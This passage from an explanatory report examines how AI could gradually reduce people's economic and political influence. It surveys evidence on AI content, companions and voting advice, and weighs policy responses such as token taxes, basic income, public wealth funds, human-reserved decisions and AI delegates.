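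The upload figure measures how cheap music has become to make. The listening figure is closer to a measure of cultural influence and is reassuring, but it partly reflects Deezer's decision to label AI tracks and keep them out of its recommendations. People apparently don't avoid AI tracks by ear, since 97% of the 9,000 people in a 2025 survey commissioned by Deezer couldn't reliably tell AI music from human music. AI tracks might be played far more on a service that recommended them to save on royalties.

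Web text shows a similar gap. The marketing firm Graphite sampled 65,000 online articles for *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025). It found that AI's share of new articles had reached about half by late 2024 and then levelled off. But people wrote about 86% of the articles that appeared in Google's search results. Graphite relied on AI-detection software, which makes mistakes and struggles with text that a person and an AI wrote together. Many of the AI-written articles are probably advertising that hardly anyone reads.

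Both examples suggest that counting what machines produce exaggerates their influence on culture. They also show that people now reach most of that output through a few companies' ranking systems. If AI-made work starts to spread faster than human-made work, the change should appear first in what these systems recommend.

### Companions and voting advice

For *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), the American charity Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 teenagers and found that 72% had tried an AI companion and about half used one at least a few times a month. These figures include teenagers who chatted to a fictional character out of curiosity, and 80% of users spent more time with real friends than with AI companions. Strong attachment seems to be much rarer. Anthropic found severe attachment in about 1 in 1,200 Claude conversations and severe dependency in about 1 in 2,500, although people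 who want a companion mostly use other products. Some lonely people may gain from a companion without losing any human company. To detect a loss, researchers would have to follow the same people for years and see whether they gave up friendships.

Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, 21% of adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In a test of seven chatbots, 14% of their October answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date (NPR, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, 2026). Someone who missed a deadline because of such an answer would lose their vote, a small but direct loss of influence.

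The 21% measures use, and the survey can't show whether anyone changed their mind. Many of these people would otherwise have relied on a search engine, a party leaflet or a relative's opinion. If chatbots changed the choice of one in twenty of them, about 1% of votes would change, which could decide a close race. Newspapers have had that much influence too, but readers know which ones lean left or right. A few AI models advise voters of every party, so any slant the models shared would push all those voters the same way.

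### The measurements that are missing

The argument for gradual disempowerment depends on whether people could take back the decisions they have delegated to AI, but hardly anyone measures this. Hospitals already practise working without their computers. A tax office could similarly switch off its AI systems for one day each year and count how many cases its staff could still handle. A fall from 80% of its normal cases one year to 30% five years later would be much better evidence of growing dependence than the number of AI projects the office had listed.

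It would also help if government agencies recorded how often officials overruled AI systems, whether those decisions stood, and who turned out to be right. Officials might object less often because the systems had improved, so agencies would also need to check regularly whether officials still caught mistakes planted to test them. Companies could report the same figures, along with how much their AI agents spent without review.

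The most valuable new evidence on states would be an up-to-date study of how closely policy follows public opinion in several countries with very different levels of AI use. If governments that automated more also became less responsive, even after researchers allowed for wealth, polarisation and earlier trends, that would be direct evidence of lost influence. Kulveit and colleagues leave open where the tipping points are, and finding them requires data from before people reach them.

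## Measures to keep people influential

A government could try to protect people from disempowerment by giving them income, such as a state pension. It could also give them leverage, meaning the ability to withhold something others need, such as a soldier's freedom to refuse an unlawful order. Income alone lasts only as long as the provider keeps paying, so it also matters whom people would depend on.

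Kulveit and colleagues offer several proposals but admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. They expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps while people look for something better.

### Taxing AI use

About three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026). If AI replaced workers, governments would need to collect money from other sources. One idea is to tax tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. AI companies often charge their customers by the token.

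*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes taxing AI tokens at the point of sale. With a 10% tax, an AI company that charged $1 for tokens would owe $0.10 to the government of the customer's country. The company couldn't avoid the tax by moving its data centres to a tax haven, and countries without AI companies would still collect revenue.

The hard part is checking how many tokens a company has really sold. Irwin and colleagues propose up to three steps:

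1. The cloud company whose computers run the model checks the reported count against its own records, without looking inside the model.
2. If that fails, the AI company pays a standard amount based on how many tokens that kind of model normally uses. Norway has taxed oil in a similar way.
3. If that fails too, auditors inspect how the model produced its output.

Nobody has yet made the first two steps reliable. Models generate reasoning that auditors can't see, and a company can split the same sentence into more or fewer tokens. For now, auditors would need the third step, which is harder to write into law because it exposes companies' secrets. A firm that runs an open model on its own computers would escape all three, so Irwin and colleagues suggest studying an international register of advanced chips.

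A tax on computing operations would be easier to check. But if a company halved the computing needed to build a website, its tax would halve too, even though the AI would replace just as much human work.

Irwin and colleagues would tax AI services only when consumers buy them, not when businesses do. Korinek and Lockwood explain in Brookings' *Future tax policy* that taxing the consumption of AI services doesn't discourage investment the way taxing the underlying capital does. But exempting businesses greatly weakens the tax as a protection for workers. At a 10% rate, a household that spent $200 a year on an AI assistant would pay $20, while an insurer that spent $10 million on AI to replace its claims staff would pay nothing.

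A bill that Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced in August 2026 addresses job losses more directly. Large AI companies would pay a tax of 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever was greater, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The rates would rise once unemployment passed 5%. The tax would fund jobs in areas such as housebuilding and child care. A firm that used an open model to cut its workforce costs would pay the tax itself, according to a statement from Casar's office, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026).

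The starting rates would replace very little of the lost revenue. The US government collects roughly $5 trillion a year. If AI reduced its revenue from taxes on labour by a tenth, it would lose about $375 billion. AI companies would need $12.5 trillion in sales for a 3% tax on those sales to replace that amount.

Senator Mark Kelly has proposed an "AI Horizon Fund" that would be funded by taxes on technology companies (Roll Call, *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'*, 2026). Leahey (2026) notes that Kelly's bill puts a price on computational processing but measures it in units of 10 kilobytes of data. By that measure, a two-megabyte photo counts for as much as 200 short contracts.

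All these taxes go to the government. Citizens gain only if the government passes the money on, and the government comes to depend on the companies that pay.

### Cash payments

The simplest way to pass the money on is to send everyone the same amount. In June 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. He would fund it by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* reserves basic income for unprecedented unemployment and describes this as "novel economic territory".

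A basic income gives people some leverage over others, because they can turn down a bad job, join a long strike or help to pay for a lawsuit. But they can't use it to bargain with the government that pays it, and Kulveit and colleagues warn about this shift in dependence. A government could also punish its critics more easily if officials decided each person's payment than if every adult received the same sum automatically.

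Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend since 1982, from a fund that invests part of the state's oil revenue. The payments vary a lot. They were $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025, according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill from U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders.

Alaska's constitution bars the state from spending the principal of its Permanent Fund, but it doesn't guarantee residents an annual dividend. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, facing a large deficit, vetoed about half the money for that year's payment. A state senator sued, and in 2017 Alaska's Supreme Court ruled that the legislature and governor could set the amount each year. The dividend has survived largely because it is popular and Alaskans vote.

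### Ownership that a constitution protects

A country could instead give all citizens shares and guarantee their right to them in its constitution. This would protect citizens better from politicians, but not from changes in the economy.

| What goes wrong | Cash payment under an ordinary law | Shares that a constitution protects |
|---|---|---|
| A new majority wants the money | It can end the payment with one vote | It must amend the constitution or find a way round it |
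| The government ignores the courts | The payment can stop | Nobody enforces the owner's claim |
| Profits move to new companies | The government can tax those companies | The shares lose value |
| The recipient needs money quickly | She waits for the next payment | She may sell her shares for too little |

Russia's experience shows the danger in the last row. In 1992 it began giving citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and a small group ended up with much of the country's industry. A ban on selling would prevent this but give people less control over what they owned.

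The United States has already adopted a modest form of individual ownership. The government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each child born from 2025 to 2028. At 7% annual growth, that would be worth about $3,400 when the child turned 18. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes extending such accounts to all working-age adults in stages, and partly funding them with shares in AI companies. It wants the accounts to start before disruption is visible, because savings take time to grow. It accepts that the accounts couldn't make up for permanent job losses if those came soon.

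### Public funds

Sanders's bill would give the public a much larger stake, owned collectively. Any company that took in more than $200 million a year from AI would have to issue new shares to the government until it held half. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, reducing its existing owners' stake from 100% to 50%.

A seven-person commission would vote the government's shares and choose as many directors as those shares allowed. The president would appoint its members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and no more than four could belong to one party. The directors would promote goals such as public safety and workers' welfare, even at the expense of profit.

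Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's value each year on direct payments or on services such as health care. If the fund held $2 trillion in shares, that would be $100 billion, or just under $300 per American. It's unclear where the cash would come from. The bill wouldn't require the fund to sell shares to make payments, and Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI aren't profitable, so they are unlikely to pay dividends soon.

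The bill would give the commission real leverage over AI companies, but citizens would depend on the president and Congress to choose good commissioners, and on Congress for any payment. The Senate sent the bill to its Finance Committee on 18 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026).

OpenAI has also proposed a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and the wider economy, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", so the proposal is much less of a commitment than a bill. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine suggest requiring such a fund to pay a set percentage directly to citizens, which would remove the yearly decision that cut Alaska's dividend. They also raise the possibility of a constitutional duty on governments to meet basic needs.

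### Decisions reserved for people

Requiring people to make certain decisions preserves the leverage that judges, officials and soldiers have because they can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues propose requiring human oversight of critical decisions. Drago and Laine would ban AI systems from owning assets, sitting on boards or serving as senior executives. They would introduce the ban before companies have any reason to try these arrangements.

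Since 2018, EU data protection law has restricted fully automated decisions that seriously affect people, such as refusing a loan. A company might try to avoid the restriction by having an employee approve whatever the machine recommends, or by splitting the decision between two firms. In 2023 the EU's highest court made the second method harder. A German credit agency had argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court ruled that the score itself was an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it.

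Military rules are looser. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but doesn't require a person to approve each target.

Rules like these can also keep less competent decision-makers in charge. Suppose AI would get 2% of benefit claims wrong and officials get 8% wrong. If an agency had officials decide all of its 100,000 claims a year, it would make 6,000 more mistakes than if it used AI, many of them at the expense of people who need the money. Drago and Laine themselves expect that keeping people involved will eventually slow companies down and produce worse results.

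A government could reduce this cost by letting AI decide routine claims, with a right of appeal to a person. It could reserve human decisions for cases in which an official's refusal might protect everyone, such as firing on a crowd, detaining someone without trial or certifying an election. The number of people involved also matters, because a ruler can find one willing officer much more easily than a thousand.

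### AI delegates

An AI delegate would represent one person, much as a lawyer does, but cheaply enough for everyone to have one. If a city planned to close a bus route, a resident's delegate could read the plan, notice that it would double her journey to hospital, find 400 neighbours with the same problem and draft an alternative for them all to approve. Kulveit and colleagues hope delegates could keep up with the AI systems that companies and governments use, which people could not do alone.

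Drago and Laine think delegates could also earn money. Each person's AI delegate would do business using her judgement and local knowledge, and she would receive the income and pay tax on it. This income looks insecure. Unless she knew something that other AI agents couldn't find out, competition could push her delegate's earnings down towards the cost of its compute, as Davidson expects for AI wages.

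Delegates mainly give people a better voice. The city could ignore 400 well-argued objections as easily as four, unless residents could also vote the council out or take it to court. People would also depend on the companies that build and run their delegates. Irwin and colleagues point to research on "agentic inequality", meaning differences in whether people have AI agents, how many they have and how good those agents are. A property developer with 10,000 excellent agents might easily outmanoeuvre residents with one cheap agent each.

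### Faster and stronger democracy

Drago and Laine worry that a president using AI could act too fast for courts and legislatures to respond. If a ministry issued one new rule a day and a court needed two years to strike one down, about 730 rules would take effect before the first judgment. Drago and Laine want faster courts and legislatures, limits on campaign money, and AI tools that show which companies lobbied for a bill. These measures would strengthen leverage that citizens already have, but that leverage would still depend on officials obeying the courts.

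Sahoo proposes permanent citizens' assemblies, with members drawn by lot and the power to set binding rules for AI in culture. They would work in 18-month cycles, which Sahoo accepts is too slow for AI, so companies would need permission before releasing a new kind of product. Ireland took about as long as one cycle to go from the first meeting of a citizens' assembly in October 2016 to the May 2018 vote that lifted its constitutional ban on abortion. Sahoo's assemblies would have much more power than the Irish one, which could only advise, and the permission rule would hold back useful products along with harmful ones.

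### Spreading AI widely

Drago and Laine's main programme is to "avert, diffuse, democratize". Averting means building defences against disasters that AI might cause, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and rewriting insecure software. They hope these defences would give governments less reason to put all advanced AI under one authority, which they consider the most likely route to disempowerment.

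Diffusing means building AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, and making it cheap enough for individuals. An AI system that costs $20,000 a year may be a bargain for a company that wants to replace an employee, but the employee probably can't afford it. Drago and Laine also want small firms to control their own data and run models on their own computers.

If this worked, it would give people more leverage than any payment could, because employers and governments would still need them. But that leverage would last only as long as a person with AI did better than AI alone. Drago and Laine accept that this advantage won't be permanent. In April 2025 they expected it to last at least a few more years, partly because AI was bad at long tasks. AI agents have since become much better at those.

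Spreading AI widely would also make it harder to tax. A token tax would miss, for example, a small firm that runs an open model on its own computer. A register of chips might help tax inspectors find such firms, but the government would then also know who could run powerful AI, which would bring back some of the central control that Drago and Laine want to avoid.

### Evasion and countries that stay out

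Most limits on AI reduce output somewhat. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the more output a rule sacrifices, the harder companies will try to get round it. They also fear that if only some countries accept this loss, the most powerful economies will be those whose people have the least influence. Anthropic makes a similar point about firms. It would support rules to slow job losses if unemployment were around 10%, but only if the rules applied to the whole industry.

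Smaller countries may have little choice about whether to tax tokens. Canada dropped its tax on digital services in June 2025, after Donald Trump broke off trade talks over it. Irwin and colleagues expect the United States and China to put similar pressure on countries that tax tokens, and think a large group such as the European Union would be better able to resist.

### Acting now or waiting

There is a reasonable case for waiting until the problems are clearer. Nobody knows whether AI will cause a short shock or a lasting fall in the demand for workers, and the two need different remedies. Later governments will have better data. Anthropic warns that some measures that help in a short shock could make a lasting fall worse, because they tie people's income more closely to jobs. A badly designed tax could also delay useful AI.

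The best argument for acting early is that people can still influence governments. In a survey Ramzanali cites, 64% of voters in the most closely contested US states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. Politicians might care less about such a majority if they no longer needed voters' work or taxes.

Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass a token tax before they lose the incentive to, but suggest phasing it in only once AI profits are enormous. A government could do both by passing the law now and keeping the rate very low until some trigger was met. The low rate would do little harm if predictions of mass job losses proved wrong.

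Choosing the trigger would be difficult. Casar's bill relies on unemployment. In November 2026, the US unemployment rate was only 4.0%, so the tax would have stayed at its starting rate even though labour's share of income had just reached a record low. Anthropic also uses unemployment as its main trigger, but recommends watching wages and the labour share as well.

A trigger wouldn't work for rules on automated soldiers and police, because these rules would have to be in force before a government stopped needing human ones.
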